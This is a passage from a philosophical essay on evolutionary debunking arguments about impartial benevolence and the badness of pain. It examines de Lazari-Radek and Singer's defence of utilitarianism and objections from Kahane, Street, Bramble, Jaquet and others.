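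Andes relies more on a different argument, that debunking is irrelevant to the dualism if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right about reason. In their view, belief in a self-evident principle can be justified even if it has a cause, and an egoist can say the same about egoism. Crisp makes a similar point and extends it to kin altruism, which he thinks can resist debunking even though selection would favour such a view.

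Hooker's account of their method suggests an answer. When two widely shared intuitions conflict and only one has an explanation that is not truth-tracking, they think we have good reason to give the other more weight. Sidgwick's two principles conflict, so at least one must be false as he understood it, but he could not tell which through careful reflection. It seems reasonable to ask how people came to believe each one, even though the answer will not prove either false. Andes's argument therefore doesn't make the origins of these beliefs irrelevant, but his claim that benevolence has an evolutionary source would remove its advantage if true.

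### Other explanations of belief in impartiality

Processes other than natural selection can also produce beliefs without tracking truth. Hooker's examples are a religion that an emperor imposes on his subjects, the influence of a charismatic person, and a common confusion between ideas. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's test covers all such processes, but Cofnas complains that they consider only evolution in detail. A rival explanation must also account for the strict principle of giving everybody equal weight. Explaining wider sympathy may not be enough, because many people feel sympathy for strangers and donate to them but would still put their own children first.

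Impartial benevolence may be small-group concern extended by habit. People evolved to care about those around them, most of whom were relatives or partners in cooperation. Someone who now lives among strangers, or sees them suffering on television, may respond to them in the same way. Researchers could test this by comparing people who grew up in large, mixed societies with those who grew up in small communities of kin. If habit extends concern, people from large societies should care more about outsiders, and both groups should care less about people who seem more distant or unfamiliar.

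Such findings would help to explain wider sympathy but not strict impartiality, since concern that spreads by habit would probably remain stronger for people close to home. To reach equal concern, a person has to reason that distance and group membership should not matter. Kahane, quoted in *Out Of Their Depth?*, calls universal altruism a "reasoned extension" of the partial kinds that evolution produces.

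Singer's escalator of reason seems to describe this process, because people on it start with concern for their own group and reason their way to concern for others. That fits awkwardly with his later claim that impartial benevolence does not depend on partial concern. He could reply that living in groups only led people to consider impartial benevolence, and is not a premise in the argument for it. Similarly, dividing food may have led people to arithmetic, but proofs in arithmetic do not use facts about food as premises.

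**Reputation and signalling.** People prefer to cooperate with someone who treats others fairly, and sincerely believing in fairness is a good way to seem fair. An impartial principle might spread because it makes those who hold it attractive partners. Evidence for this would be that people endorse impartial principles more strongly when others are watching, that those who endorse them find better partners, and that they gain more from these partnerships than they lose by helping others.

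This could explain fairness and generosity towards strangers in public. It is less likely to explain strict impartiality, because people also want their friends and spouses to be loyal. A husband who thought his wife's good mattered no more than a stranger's might be less attractive than one who was fair at work and devoted at home. The driver on the empty road also wouldn't improve his reputation by stopping, although he might stop out of a habit he had formed when others could see him.

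Signalling would also be a problem for de Lazari-Radek and Singer if people often endorsed impartial benevolence without acting on it. If most people who hold the belief make only small sacrifices for strangers, it barely reduces their reproductive success, so selection could fail to eliminate it or even favour it because it improves their reputation.

**Social usefulness.** Groups may encourage impartial principles because such principles make it easier to live together. Cofnas draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm to argue that, from at least the early Middle Palaeolithic, coalitions of the majority controlled human bands and enforced rules for the common good. Such a coalition would have had good reason to oppose anyone who demanded special treatment. Cofnas also suggests that liberal values have spread in more recent times because many people support them out of self-interest,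 and because it is easier to empathise with others in prosperous societies with little violence.

Historians could support this explanation by showing that impartial principles spread mainly when powerful groups imposed them or when societies became richer and safer, rather than when people heard new arguments. Neither of Cofnas's processes leads all the way to impartial benevolence. A band's rules can serve its own members at the expense of its neighbours, and liberal societies give people equal rights while letting parents favour their children.

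Religion may come closer to explaining impartial benevolence. Hooker suggests that utilitarian intuitions may have spread through their connection with the idea of a perfectly impartial and benevolent god. Everyone's good would matter equally to such a god, which is close to what Sidgwick meant by "the point of view of the Universe". People who grew up with this idea might keep that point of view after they stopped believing in the god. But most religious believers have also accepted special duties to their families, so something else must explain why a few philosophers stopped treating these duties as basic principles.

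The religious explanation bears on the agreement that de Lazari-Radek and Singer cite as evidence. Cofnas denies that the Golden Rule's appearance in different traditions shows that careful thinkers independently found impartial benevolence self-evident, and he offers an explanation of why belief in the principle arose in a particular intellectual community. The agreement would be stronger evidence that the belief comes from reason if people from unrelated traditions had independently arrived at the strict principle, and not just at the Golden Rule.

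These explanations are speculative, but Cofnas argues that evolutionary explanations of egoism and duties to kin are speculative too. He calls them "how-possibly explanations", a term from the philosopher of biology Robert Brandon, because they combine known mechanisms with guesses about the conditions in which those mechanisms operated. De Lazari-Radek and Singer have debunked egoism and partiality only if such explanations can debunk a belief, and in that case a critic needs only a plausible explanation of the same kind to debunk impartial benevolence. Cofnas thinks they can, because if natural causes could account for a moral belief, there is no need to suppose that independent moral truths exist as well. He compares moral beliefs to visions of an afterlife in near-death experiences, which scientists can plausibly explain by natural causes, although they have not settled on one explanation.

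De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that some of these explanations are better than others. Kin selection predicts that people will favour close relatives, whereas habit, reputation and social usefulness mostly predict wider sympathy or fairness within limits. In the most plausible rival explanation, people who already care about others also reason that distance and group membership are arbitrary grounds for caring less. Whether that explanation debunks impartial benevolence depends on whether people can discover a moral truth through such reasoning or only make their existing attitudes more consistent.

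## Whether evolved reason can find moral truth

De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that belief in impartial benevolence is reliable because careful thinkers reach it by reasoning and natural selection did not produce it. But people also reach false beliefs by reasoning, so even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if reasoning about what people ought to do tends to lead to the truth. Several critics doubt that a capacity that evolved for practical purposes would do that.

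### The by-product objection

Hauskeller thinks the package claim works against de Lazari-Radek and Singer. If selection favoured a general ability to reason, and belief in impartial benevolence is a by-product of that ability, then this already explains the belief, and adding that the belief is true explains nothing more. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that no obvious explanation of the belief leaves out its truth, but Hauskeller thinks they have supplied one themselves.

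He also finds it odd to trust reason most where it is least useful. If selection favoured reason because it helped people survive, and not because it led to the truth, why would reason lead to the truth in the few cases where its conclusions don't help survival? In *La réponse naturelle*, Aubé Beaudoin (2015) gives examples of false beliefs that selection probably did not produce, such as the once obvious-seeming beliefs that witches should be burned and disobedient slaves beaten. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that culture explains those beliefs, and that their test excludes any process that doesn't track truth. They then have to show that culture doesn't also explain impartial benevolence.

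As it stands, Hauskeller's objection would also count against well-justified mathematical beliefs. Belief in Fermat's last theorem is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, but mathematicians have good reason to believe it because they have followed a proof, and each step of a valid proof preserves truth. A belief can therefore be a by-product of evolution and still come from a process that tracks truth. De Lazari-Radek and Singer need to identify a process that tracks moral truth as proof tracks mathematical truth.

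Davies argues that they have not done so. People can use reason to work out whether the bus or the train will get them home sooner, because the answer depends on ordinary features of the world. But saying that a moral belief comes from reason doesn't explain how reason gives anyone access to moral facts. He also suggests that the package could include a tendency to make certain mistakes. Missing a real reason may be more dangerous than imagining one, so selection may have made people too ready to find reasons. Face recognition is similarly very useful but also makes people see a man in the moon. Davies admits that his evolutionary explanation is only a story, but it shows that a belief can come from a useful capacity and still be mistaken.

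Hauskeller also doubts that debunking egoism would make it irrational to live as an egoist. Someone who learns that natural selection produced his self-concern has reason to doubt that he objectively ought to put himself first. But Hauskeller thinks that if this person wants to survive, it is still perfectly rational for him to look after himself first. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would reply that a desire explains what a person does but does not give him a normative reason to do it. That reply depends on their view that people can use reason to judge aims as well as to pursue them.

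### Reflection with contaminated tools

Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value, but she thinks it can only test value judgements against other judgements that selection also shaped. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

Suppose the driver on the winter road feels that his brother's life matters more than a stranger's, but decides on reflection that kinship is an arbitrary reason for counting one life more than another. This conclusion relies on a judgement about which differences matter, and Street would ask where that judgement came from. If it developed out of evolved attitudes, the driver has made his values more consistent but may be no closer to the truth.

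De Lazari-Radek and Singer can avoid part of this objection because they reject reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. They think a person sees that impartial benevolence is true by considering the principle itself, without needing to check it against other value judgements. Crisp agrees with them in rejecting reflective equilibrium, especially where it ignores the evolutionary and cultural history of common-sense morality.

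However, de Lazari-Radek and Singer's evidence that reason can find moral truth includes the intuition that Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, and this intuition may have an evolutionary explanation. Davies points out that creatures who ignored parts of their future would plan badly and not last long. Creatures who believed they had objective reasons to care about their future would be better at resisting temptation. If this explanation is plausible, the intuition fails de Lazari-Radek and Singer's own condition on an intuition's origin.

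Davies's explanation doesn't easily extend to the judgement that kinship and group membership are arbitrary, since acting on that judgement would usually lower fitness. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could say that selection did not distort this judgement, at least. But Hauskeller's objection applies again, because the judgement may still be false.

### Self-evidence

Aubé Beaudoin calls de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument a "natural reply" to Street, borrowing the term from the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau. Realists who give this reply look for reliable moral judgements that evolution did not influence, and use them to correct the rest. Aubé Beaudoin thinks de Lazari-Radek and Singer have developed it most fully, and he makes two objections.

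One objection is to philosophical intuitionism, the view that the ultimate principles of ethics are self-evident and need no support from other beliefs. Intuitionism is attractive because it stops a regress. Unless some beliefs justify themselves, every reason needs a further reason. The philosopher David Brink replied that no belief about the world can itself be the reason for thinking it true, and he regarded self-justification as circular reasoning with the smallest possible circle.

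Aubé Beaudoin observes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer do not in fact let impartial benevolence justify itself. They argue that it meets their conditions on reflection, agreement and origin, which is to support it by inference from other beliefs. Intuitionists can answer that a principle may have both kinds of support. Against them, Aubé Beaudoin cites Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who lists five situations in which a belief needs independent confirmation:

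- The believer is partial.
- People disagree, and there is no independent reason to prefer one side.
- Emotions are likely to influence the judgement.
- The circumstances can produce illusions.
- The belief comes from a source of doubtful reliability.

Moral beliefs often fit at least one of these descriptions. Even the order in which people hear the options can change their moral judgements. Aubé Beaudoin concludes that self-evidence alone gives a moral principle very little justification, if any. He adds that intuitionists have no clear procedure for telling whether a belief is self-evident, so it is hard to see what could refute them.

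This objection has a limited effect on De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument. They already ask for agreement and an acceptable origin, which are forms of independent confirmation, so they could give up the claim that the principle is self-evident and keep most of their argument. Aubé Beaudoin accepts that other versions of the natural reply could do without self-evidence. But the less the argument relies on self-evidence, the more it depends on agreement and on the claim about origins.

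### Luck and moral truth

Aubé Beaudoin thinks his other objection defeats every version of the natural reply. If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, people who know moral truths have been lucky in two ways. A process unrelated to moral truth gave them a sophisticated ability to recognise it. Many of the judgements they accept after reflection, such as that one should help a relative before a stranger, also happen to be ones that selection would favour.

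De Lazari-Radek and Singer deny that they rely on luck. They say selection and moral truth are related because selection produced reason, which people use to grasp moral truth. Aubé Beaudoin replies that moral truth plays no part in their explanation of why reason evolved. Abstract mathematics, he argues, may extend a basic ability to count that helped people because it gave correct answers, but nothing similar connects the usefulness of reason to the truth of impartial benevolence.

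Street also argues that the ability to grasp truths about value, like the human eye, is too complex and specialised to have arisen as an accidental by-product of something else. De Lazari-Radek and Singer don't think moral insight is a specialised ability, so the comparison may not apply. But they still have to explain why an all-purpose ability to reason would be suited to grasping moral truths.

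They have an easier answer to the other piece of luck because they reject many of the judgements that selection favours, which leaves less overlap to explain. Aubé Beaudoin thinks this only moves the coincidence from moral truths to moral concepts. Selection gave people altruistic tendencies towards kin and partners, and people then learned through reason that altruism towards everyone is good, but those tendencies don't explain why it is good. He finds it implausible that selection would give people attitudes about every major moral topic, including fairness, hierarchy and sex, if those attitudes almost never bore on what is right.

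The overlap in topics is less surprising than he suggests. Selection shapes how people treat one another because that affects how many descendants they have, and ethics is about how people should treat one another. Similarly, people have evolved expectations about moving objects, and physicists, who also study moving objects, sometimes find those expectations wrong. Two processes can concern the same subject without any coincidence, but it is difficult to explain why one of them would give the right answers.

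Aubé Beaudoin prefers antirealism, the view that the moral judgements people accept after reflection depend on the attitudes they started with. For those who want to remain realists, he recommends a third-factor explanation, in which some further fact explains both why certain attitudes evolved and why they are roughly true. Such a fact would remove the apparent coincidence, as learning about magnetism does for two magnets that move together. A realist could then argue that evolution gave people altruistic tendencies close enough to the truth for them to work out the strict principle.

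De Lazari-Radek and Singer cannot easily accept this proposal, because they agree with Kahane that extending an arbitrary concern does not justify it. Kahane imagines a madman who counts the blades of grass in his yard. A visitor tells him that the yard's boundary is arbitrary, so he should count the blades everywhere. The advice is consistent, but the madman had no good reason to count grass in the first place.

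### The comparison with mathematics

De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend impartial benevolence by saying that people can grasp moral truths by reasoning, as they grasp mathematical truths. But they also say that false arithmetic would have harmed our ancestors while false moral beliefs could have helped them, and they rely on this difference to debunk egoism and duties to kin. Crisp's egoist denies the difference, saying that the usefulness of self-concern doesn't undermine egoism any more than the usefulness of arithmetic undermines the belief that 7 + 5 = 12.

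De Cruz (2016) describes both sides of the debate about whether the difference is real. Joyce claimed that nobody can explain how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors without assuming that the belief is true. Justin Clarke-Doane disagrees. In his chapter *Debunking Arguments*, he imagines two creatures hiding behind bushes, with one lion to the left and one to the right. One creature believes that 1 + 1 = 2. The other believes that 1 + 1 = 0, so it walks out and gets eaten.

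Clarke-Doane points out that the first creature survived because of a fact about lions, whereas "1 + 1 = 2" is a statement about numbers. The fact about lions is that if there is exactly one lion on the left and exactly one on the right, and no lion is in both places, then there are exactly two. Logicians can state this fact using only "some", "all", "not" and "is the same as", without referring to numbers. So the belief about numbers could have been useful whether or not it was true, just like a moral belief.

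Critics replied that a fact about lions does not explain why the same belief is also useful for dealing with cliffs and everything else. Clarke-Doane suggests that a more general principle of logic could explain this, but admits that many philosophers find our knowledge of such principles as mysterious as our knowledge of arithmetic.

Clarke-Doane (2012), in *Morality and Mathematics*, had already argued that anyone who rejects moral realism on evolutionary grounds has reason to reject mathematical realism too. If debunking works against both kinds of realism, de Lazari-Radek and Singer can no longer use mathematics as an example of people using reason to find truths that gave their ancestors no evolutionary advantage. If it works against neither, their case against egoism and duties to kin fails.

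Clarke-Doane's suggestion about when debunking works is also awkward for them. He thinks it may succeed only if it gives people reason to doubt that their beliefs are secure, for example by showing that they could easily have had false ones. Most philosophers think that basic moral principles are necessary truths if they are true at all, so the principles could not have been different. If selection also made belief in a principle almost inevitable, people could not easily have believed something else, so an evolutionary explanation might make a true belief more secure. By this standard, belief in duties to one's children could be more secure than belief in impartial benevolence, which only some people reach. Clarke-Doane is not certain that this is the right standard.

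Even if he is wrong and selection did favour true arithmetic, that would give little support to the package claim. Creatures who miscounted lions tended to die, so selection could improve the ability to count. Mathematicians went far beyond counting by using proofs that others can check. Nothing comparable corrected people's moral judgements. Someone who thought that suffering mattered less when it happened on the other side of a stream, for example, might do very well.

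The package claim can therefore explain why people are able to ask whether a stranger's good counts as much as their own, but not why they would answer correctly. The parts of moral reasoning that are the same as reasoning about anything else may well be reliable. For example, a person can use logic to discover that two of his principles conflict. Sidgwick had already found such a conflict between egoism and benevolence, but he could not use logic to decide which to reject.

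### Whether careful thinkers agree

The best answer for realists is that impartial benevolence is true a priori, meaning that people can know it by thinking alone. Crisp explains that, if so, we should expect rational beings to converge on it, other things being equal. Two civilisations that had never met could both discover that there is no largest prime number, and their agreement would not be luck, even if the discovery had never helped either of them survive. This also answers Hauskeller, since a person who believes a principle because they understand why it is true does not believe it independently of its truth.

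But the answer assumes that the principle is an a priori truth, and an egoist can make the same assumption about egoism. It does predict that careful thinkers will tend to agree on impartial benevolence. As Crisp objected, the religious traditions that de Lazari-Radek and Singer cite are weak evidence of such agreement. A mother can follow the Golden Rule by putting her own children first and being glad when other mothers do the same. Thinking that strangers deserve kindness also doesn't settle how much their good counts compared with a friend's.

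Philosophers have not converged either. Crisp mentions W. D. Ross, who found utilitarianism plausible but defended deontology, the view that some duties do not depend on producing the most good. Crisp thinks agreement among defenders of the main ethical theories looks as distant now as it did a century ago.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that other things are not equal, because evolved partiality distorts people's judgement. That would explain why so many thoughtful people reject strict impartiality. But if they dismiss all disagreement this way, the agreement of those who accept the principle becomes weaker evidence too. Agreement among reasoners without our evolved biases, perhaps including some AI systems, would be stronger evidence.

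Crisp draws a sceptical conclusion from the disagreement. He thinks philosophers should recognise that many of those who disagree with them are their epistemic peers, people about equally well placed to judge the question. If a philosopher disagrees with her peers and has no good reason to think she is better placed than they are, he thinks she should suspend judgement. Her views may still seem true to her, but she should give up the belief that things are as they seem to her and not as they seem to the others.

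This applies to egoists and deontologists as much as to utilitarians. Crisp suggests that philosophers should spend less time trying to convert each other and more time trying to understand each other. They might even pause the dispute between the main theories while they study how morality evolved, how people could know moral truths, and why they disagree about them.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that their debunking argument may give peers who disagree about two principles a reason to prefer one, by showing that the other has a suspect origin. But the same philosophers also disagree about the debunking argument. Crisp and Hooker reject it, and Parfit thought it had only some force. By Crisp's standard, de Lazari-Radek and Singer should suspend judgement about that argument as well.

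Crisp's standard faces a similar problem, because philosophers also disagree about how to respond to disagreement. A more moderate response is to hold disputed views with less confidence without giving them up. Singer and de Lazari-Radek come close to this when they still defend impartial benevolence but admit that their argument is not decisive.

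## Whether belief in the badness of pain survives the same test

Even if careful thinkers all agreed on impartial benevolence, they could not act on it without a theory of well-being, an account of what makes a life go well for the person living it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that their principle is "empty of content" without one. The driver on the winter road must also believe that freezing is bad for the stranger before he can conclude that he should stop.

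The theory of well-being also determines which beings have a good to count. Singer and de Lazari-Radek point out that if only autonomous action by moral agents had value in itself, impartial benevolence would require no concern for animals that cannot act in that way. To conclude that the pleasure of every sentient being matters, Sidgwick needed both benevolence and hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself.

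Natural selection seems to explain very easily why we believe that pain is bad. Street imagines a creature that enjoys the feeling of its bones breaking. Such a creature would leave few descendants. The belief therefore appears to fail de Lazari-Radek and Singer's own condition on an intuition's origin, and they concede that the evolutionary explanation is plausible.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, bases his main objection on this concession. He thinks beliefs about pleasure and pain are perhaps the easiest of all evaluative beliefs to explain by selection, with the belief that it is good to get what one wants close behind. It is much harder to see why selection would favour the belief that the best life is one of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. If a suspect origin discredits a belief, these unusual ideals may survive while the ordinary beliefs about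 pleasure, pain and getting what one wants do not. A utilitarian could then still have something to maximise, but no reason to think that suffering is bad.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had replied in advance that if every theory of well-being had a debunking explanation, nobody could prefer one theory for being the only one without such an explanation, but some theory might still be true. Kahane answers with the example of a cult whose members disagree about what makes their leader great, then discover that they admire him only because he brainwashed them. They should not simply resume their disagreement, because they no longer have any reason to think he is great.

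### Kahane's dilemma

It may seem that de Lazari-Radek and Singer could defend impartial benevolence first and leave well-being for later. Kahane argues that they can't separate the two questions:

1. To debunk egoism and partiality, they have to assume that a belief loses its justification if a process that doesn't track truth explains it.
2. Selection explains the belief that pain is bad at least as well as it explains partiality.
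3. So if their argument works against partiality, it also works against the belief that pain is bad.
4. If some defence saves the belief that pain is bad, people who believe in partiality can use the same defence.
5. So de Lazari-Radek and Singer cannot use evolution to reject partiality and still keep the belief that pain is bad.

Their own argument supports step 2. A tendency to put one's children first helps them survive only if the parent has some idea of what is good for them. If a mother put her children first but thought burns were good for them, they would soon die. Selection must therefore have favoured partiality together with beliefs about pain, pleasure and death, so anyone who explains partiality by selection has already explained the belief that pain is bad in the same way.

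Step 4 is more open to dispute. Kahane defends it by going through the ways someone might try to save the belief about pain.

### Attempts to save the belief about pain

Kahane thinks it is hopeless to deny that selection explains the belief that pain is bad. But he needs only a weaker claim, that selection is unlikely to have produced partiality without also producing that belief.

One could also say that people can see by reason that pain is bad, even though selection had already inclined them to think so. Parfit seems to take this view. But many people say they still find partiality justified after careful thought, and Sidgwick said the same about egoism. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that these people are mistaking an evolved feeling for a rational insight, a critic can say the same about the belief that pain is bad. And if reasoning alone could show that partiality is mistaken,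 de Lazari-Radek and Singer would not need the evolutionary argument.

Third-factor accounts are more elaborate and explain both why a belief evolved and why it is true. Skarsaune gives one for pleasure and pain. Suppose that pain is bad. Selection led animals to avoid pain because doing so helped them survive and reproduce, and it led humans to believe that pain is bad. That belief would then be true, although its truth did not cause anyone to hold it. The philosopher David Enoch gives a similar account that assumes survival is good.

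Skarsaune then supposes that pain is not bad. In that case people are seriously mistaken about value, but they would be mistaken wherever their beliefs came from, and moral realism allows that people could be this mistaken. He concludes that Street's dilemma poses no new problem for realists.

This defends realism, but it doesn't show that pain is bad. To show that, one must be allowed to assume that pain is bad while answering the evolutionary challenge. The assumption looks circular, though defenders of third-factor accounts reply that nobody can show that eyesight or arithmetic is reliable without relying on some beliefs about objects or numbers. Kahane doesn't try to settle whether such assumptions are legitimate. If they are, a father can assume that he has stronger reasons to help his own children than a stranger's. Selection favored this belief because parents who held it raised more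 children, and by assumption the belief is true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that people are more certain about pain than about partiality, but many parents are probably about equally certain of both.

Another option is to give up moral realism, as Street does, and let truths about value depend on people's attitudes. That would protect the belief that pain is bad, but it would also protect partiality, and most people's attitudes are far from impartial. Kahane therefore sees a choice between realism, which keeps impartial benevolence but loses the badness of pain, and antirealism, which keeps the badness of pain but loses impartial benevolence. He thinks many people would find the second much more attractive, and wonders whether de Lazari-Radek and Singer would too. Singer once told Kahane that he would lean towards antirealism if nobody could answer the evolutionary argument against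 realism.

A person with toothache may object that he doesn't need a theory to know that pain is bad, because he can feel that it is. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* defends a strong version of this idea, that "intrinsically bad" means having a certain felt quality. This is a more serious threat to step 4, because people who believe in special duties to kin can't easily make the same argument. A father may feel love for his daughter, but he doesn't feel the truth of the claim that she should come before other children.

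Kahane replies that a person can know by introspection that he is in pain, and what the pain is like, without knowing by introspection that it is bad. If the badness of pain is an objective and necessary truth, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer would presumably say, it is unclear how anyone could discover it by attending to a sensation. Selection also gives people in pain a strong tendency to believe that their pain is bad, so they may mistake that belief for something they observe. He adds that people can deny that pain is bad without misusing the word "bad". An analytic hedonist would deny that there is a gap between the feeling and its badness, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer think people grasp moral truths by reasoning, so they would have to change their view of moral knowledge to agree.

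### Bramble on why people hate pain

In their 2014 book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued that selection did not need to produce the belief that pain is bad, because pain already motivates people by the way it feels. They contrasted this with the belief that incest is wrong, which could help people resist a temptation. Jaquet doubts the contrast. Most people already feel disgust at incest, just as most already avoid pain, while masochists sometimes seek pain. He adds that the belief about pain could be a by-product of an evolved dislike of pain, which would still make its origin suspect even if the belief itself never helped anyone survive.

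In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, Bramble (2017) challenges this explanation too. He agrees that believing pain is bad would add little to the fitness of a creature that already hated pain, and might lower it by making the creature too concerned with immediate relief. He then questions whether selection produced the hatred. The usual explanation, that creatures who hated pain avoided injury, assumes that injury was already painful.

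Bramble suggests that natural selection did not produce the hatred of pain. In his example, two early creatures both hate pain and both touch something hot. Because of a random mutation, only one of them feels pain when it burns, so it pulls away and survives. Selection then favours feeling pain when injured, but only because the creatures already hated pain. A realist can then say that they hated it because it really is bad for them, and that this is so obvious that even simple animals are aware of it in some way.

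Bramble considers a third explanation, that hatred of pain and the painfulness of injury evolved together. Hating one feeling that accompanies many dangers could be more efficient than evolving a separate aversion to each. He admits that this would debunk the belief that pain is bad. But he finds it implausible, because if pain were only a signal to avoid something, any feeling would have worked. Pain, unlike other things people want to avoid, seems to deserve their hatred.

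This last step is weak, because selection could also explain why pain seems to deserve hatred. A creature that found its warning signal arbitrary might learn to ignore it. Bramble notes that young children who don't hate the feeling of pain tend to get injured and die, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that no creature can fail to notice that pain is bad. He also sets aside the possibility that the original hatred had a cause unrelated to either survival or the badness of pain.

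If Bramble is right, however, de Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer nearly all of Kahane's objection. People could know that pain is bad, and believers in partiality could not easily defend their own belief in the same way. Many animals leave their eggs and never see their young, so love of offspring does not seem to have been present in every creature before selection began to act on it.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer treat knowledge of moral truths as a side effect of a useful ability to reason, but in Bramble's account the ability to recognise some truths about value was useful from the start, and creatures had it long before they could reason. They recognised only that their own pain was bad for them. An egoist can accept that, so impartial benevolence would still need its own defence. Bramble claims only that the origins of these beliefs may vindicate de Lazari-Radek and Singer's strategy.

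### Jaquet on well-being and desire

Jaquet accepts that selection shaped people's beliefs about well-being but denies that this makes those beliefs unreliable. He proposes a hybrid view, on which moral truths are objective but truths about what is good for a person depend on that person's attitudes. According to the desire theory, for example, something is good for people if it satisfies their desires. On this view, freezing is bad for the stranger on the winter road because she doesn't want to freeze, but the driver ought to give her well-being equal weight regardless of what anyone wants.

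On this view, selection gave people a desire to avoid pain and they know they have it, so they are right to think that pain is bad for them. If selection had given them a desire for pain instead, pain would have been good for them. Hedonists can accept the hybrid view if they define pleasure as an experience towards which a person has a favourable attitude, but not if they think pleasure is a particular sensation that is good for people whether they like it or not.

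One objection is that the desire theory is itself supposed to be an objective truth, which holds whether or not anyone wants their desires satisfied, so selection might have produced belief in it as well. Jaquet thinks this is unlikely, because a hungry animal already wants to eat, and a further desire to have its desires satisfied would add little. People probably noticed that they both valued and wanted pleasure and health, and generalised. He admits that this is speculative.

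The explanation is also awkward for de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who accept that generalising from a debunked belief does not justify the result. Jaquet can answer that the beliefs about pleasure and health are true and so need no defence. But they are safely true only if well-being depends on desire, which is the theory people are supposed to have reached by generalising from them.

Another objection is that the hybrid view is ad hoc. If selection explained belief in God, it would be absurd to avoid religious doubt by concluding that God's existence depends on our attitudes. Jaquet agrees that the hybrid view needs independent support, and he takes some from Peter Railton, who argued that something can be intrinsically good for a person only if she would find it at least somewhat attractive when rational and well informed. Morality seems different. To judge whether Charles Manson's life was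 good for him, we would need to know what he wanted, but we can judge that his murders were wrong without knowing that.

This independent support means Jaquet's reply is not just a convenient way to avoid the objection, and he concludes that the evolutionary argument for utilitarianism is safe if utilitarians adopt the hybrid view. Whether de Lazari-Radek and Singer can adopt it depends on what they think pleasure is, and in 2016 they were undecided. If pleasure is a particular kind of feeling, they said, some people may not want it, and it would be odd to insist that it is good for those people. If pleasure is whatever mental state a person wants for the way it feels, they are back to defining it by desire. Only the second definition fits Jaquet's proposal.

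The hybrid view also helps defend utilitarianism more than it helps settle Sidgwick's dualism. Jaquet compares it to Kant's view that duties of prudence depend on a person's desires while moral duties do not. An egoist could say that his reasons to look after himself come from his desires and so escape debunking, as his beliefs about his own good do, but he would still have to show that there are no other reasons.

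### Acting without being sure that pain is bad

Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, grant that evolutionary arguments debunk ordinary beliefs about well-being, but argue that this often makes no difference to what people should do. They think a debunking argument should lower a person's confidence in a belief, but never to zero, because the argument might be wrong. They propose that someone who is unsure about ethics should score each option according to each moral theory, multiply each score by their confidence in that theory, and choose the option with the highest total.

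In their example, an evil mastermind will electrocute two people unless a woman electrocutes one other person. A deontological theory scores electrocuting the one person at 5 and refusing at 25, and utilitarianism reverses those scores. If pain doesn't matter, both theories score both options at 15. Suppose debunking arguments have left her 70 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 30 per cent confident in deontology.

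| Her confidence that pain is bad | Score for electrocuting | Score for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18.96 | 11.04 |
| 30% | 16.2 | 13.8 |
| 0% | 15 | 15 |

The gap between the two options narrows as she becomes less sure that pain is bad, but electrocuting remains better until her confidence reaches zero. If pain doesn't matter, neither choice is a mistake, so she can decide as if it does.

The same reasoning applies to many conflicts between impartial benevolence and partiality, because they are about how to weigh one person's good against another's, and there is nothing to weigh if nothing is good or bad for anyone. But the reasoning fails where another theory forbids an act even when it harms nobody. For example, if deontology still scores electrocuting at 10 and refusing at 20 when pain is neither good nor bad, and the woman is only 10 per cent confident that pain is bad, refusing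 scores higher overall, at 15.95 against 14.05.

Mogensen and MacAskill see little reason to become more confident in the theories of well-being that Kahane thinks might survive debunking. The idea that pain is good was never plausible, and a life of prayer looks valuable mainly to people who believe in God. Contemplation is more attractive, but selection probably shaped the value people place on knowledge too.

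Their reply preserves much of the practical importance of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument, but it does not restore the claim that people know pain is bad. It also relies on a controversial way of making decisions under moral uncertainty.

### Equal weight with nothing to weigh

If none of these replies works, impartial benevolence still rules out favouritism, but someone who accepts it doesn't know what counts as a benefit. They could comply by ignoring everyone's pain equally, or by giving everyone the same chance to live a life of ascetic contemplation.

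People hardly notice this gap because they already hate pain. An agent with no evolved aversion to pain, such as an AI system that felt nothing, would have to fill it in some other way. According to *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, a being that had never had a good or bad experience might still seek or avoid things, but would not understand what it means for something to be good or bad in itself. The agent could accept that everyone's good counts equally without understanding what "good" means.

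Jaquet's theory makes the agent's task easier. The agent could find out that the stranger on the road wants not to freeze without ever having felt cold. It could also learn from people that they think pain is bad. If selection would have led people to believe this whether or not it was true, their agreement would be poor evidence that pain is objectively bad, but still good evidence of what they want.

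## Why a principle that evolution did not favour is exposed to selection

Even if people know that pain is bad and that everyone's pain matters equally, they may not go on acting on this knowledge. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend impartial benevolence partly by arguing that acting on it does not help anyone to survive and reproduce. If acting on it makes people less likely to survive and reproduce, selection will tend to remove the disposition to do so.

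Hauskeller calls the defence paradoxical, because belief in the principle would be suspect if it helped people survive and is supposed to be credible because it doesn't. Strictly, the defence requires only that acting on the principle brings no advantage. Singer and de Lazari-Radek make the stronger claim that impartial help to strangers normally lowers fitness. The two claims have different consequences:

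| Effect of acting on the principle | Does selection explain the belief? | What selection does to the disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Raises fitness | Yes, so its origin is suspect | Spreads it |
| Makes no difference | Not directly | Leaves it to chance |
| Lowers fitness | Not directly | Tends to remove it |

The stronger claim also gives de Lazari-Radek and Singer better evidence. A belief that doesn't affect fitness could spread by accident, because selection doesn't act against it. If people keep a belief that leaves them with fewer descendants, something other than selection must be sustaining it, which the two philosophers think is reason. So the more a belief reduces fitness, the more it needs an explanation other than selection, and the faster selection should remove it.

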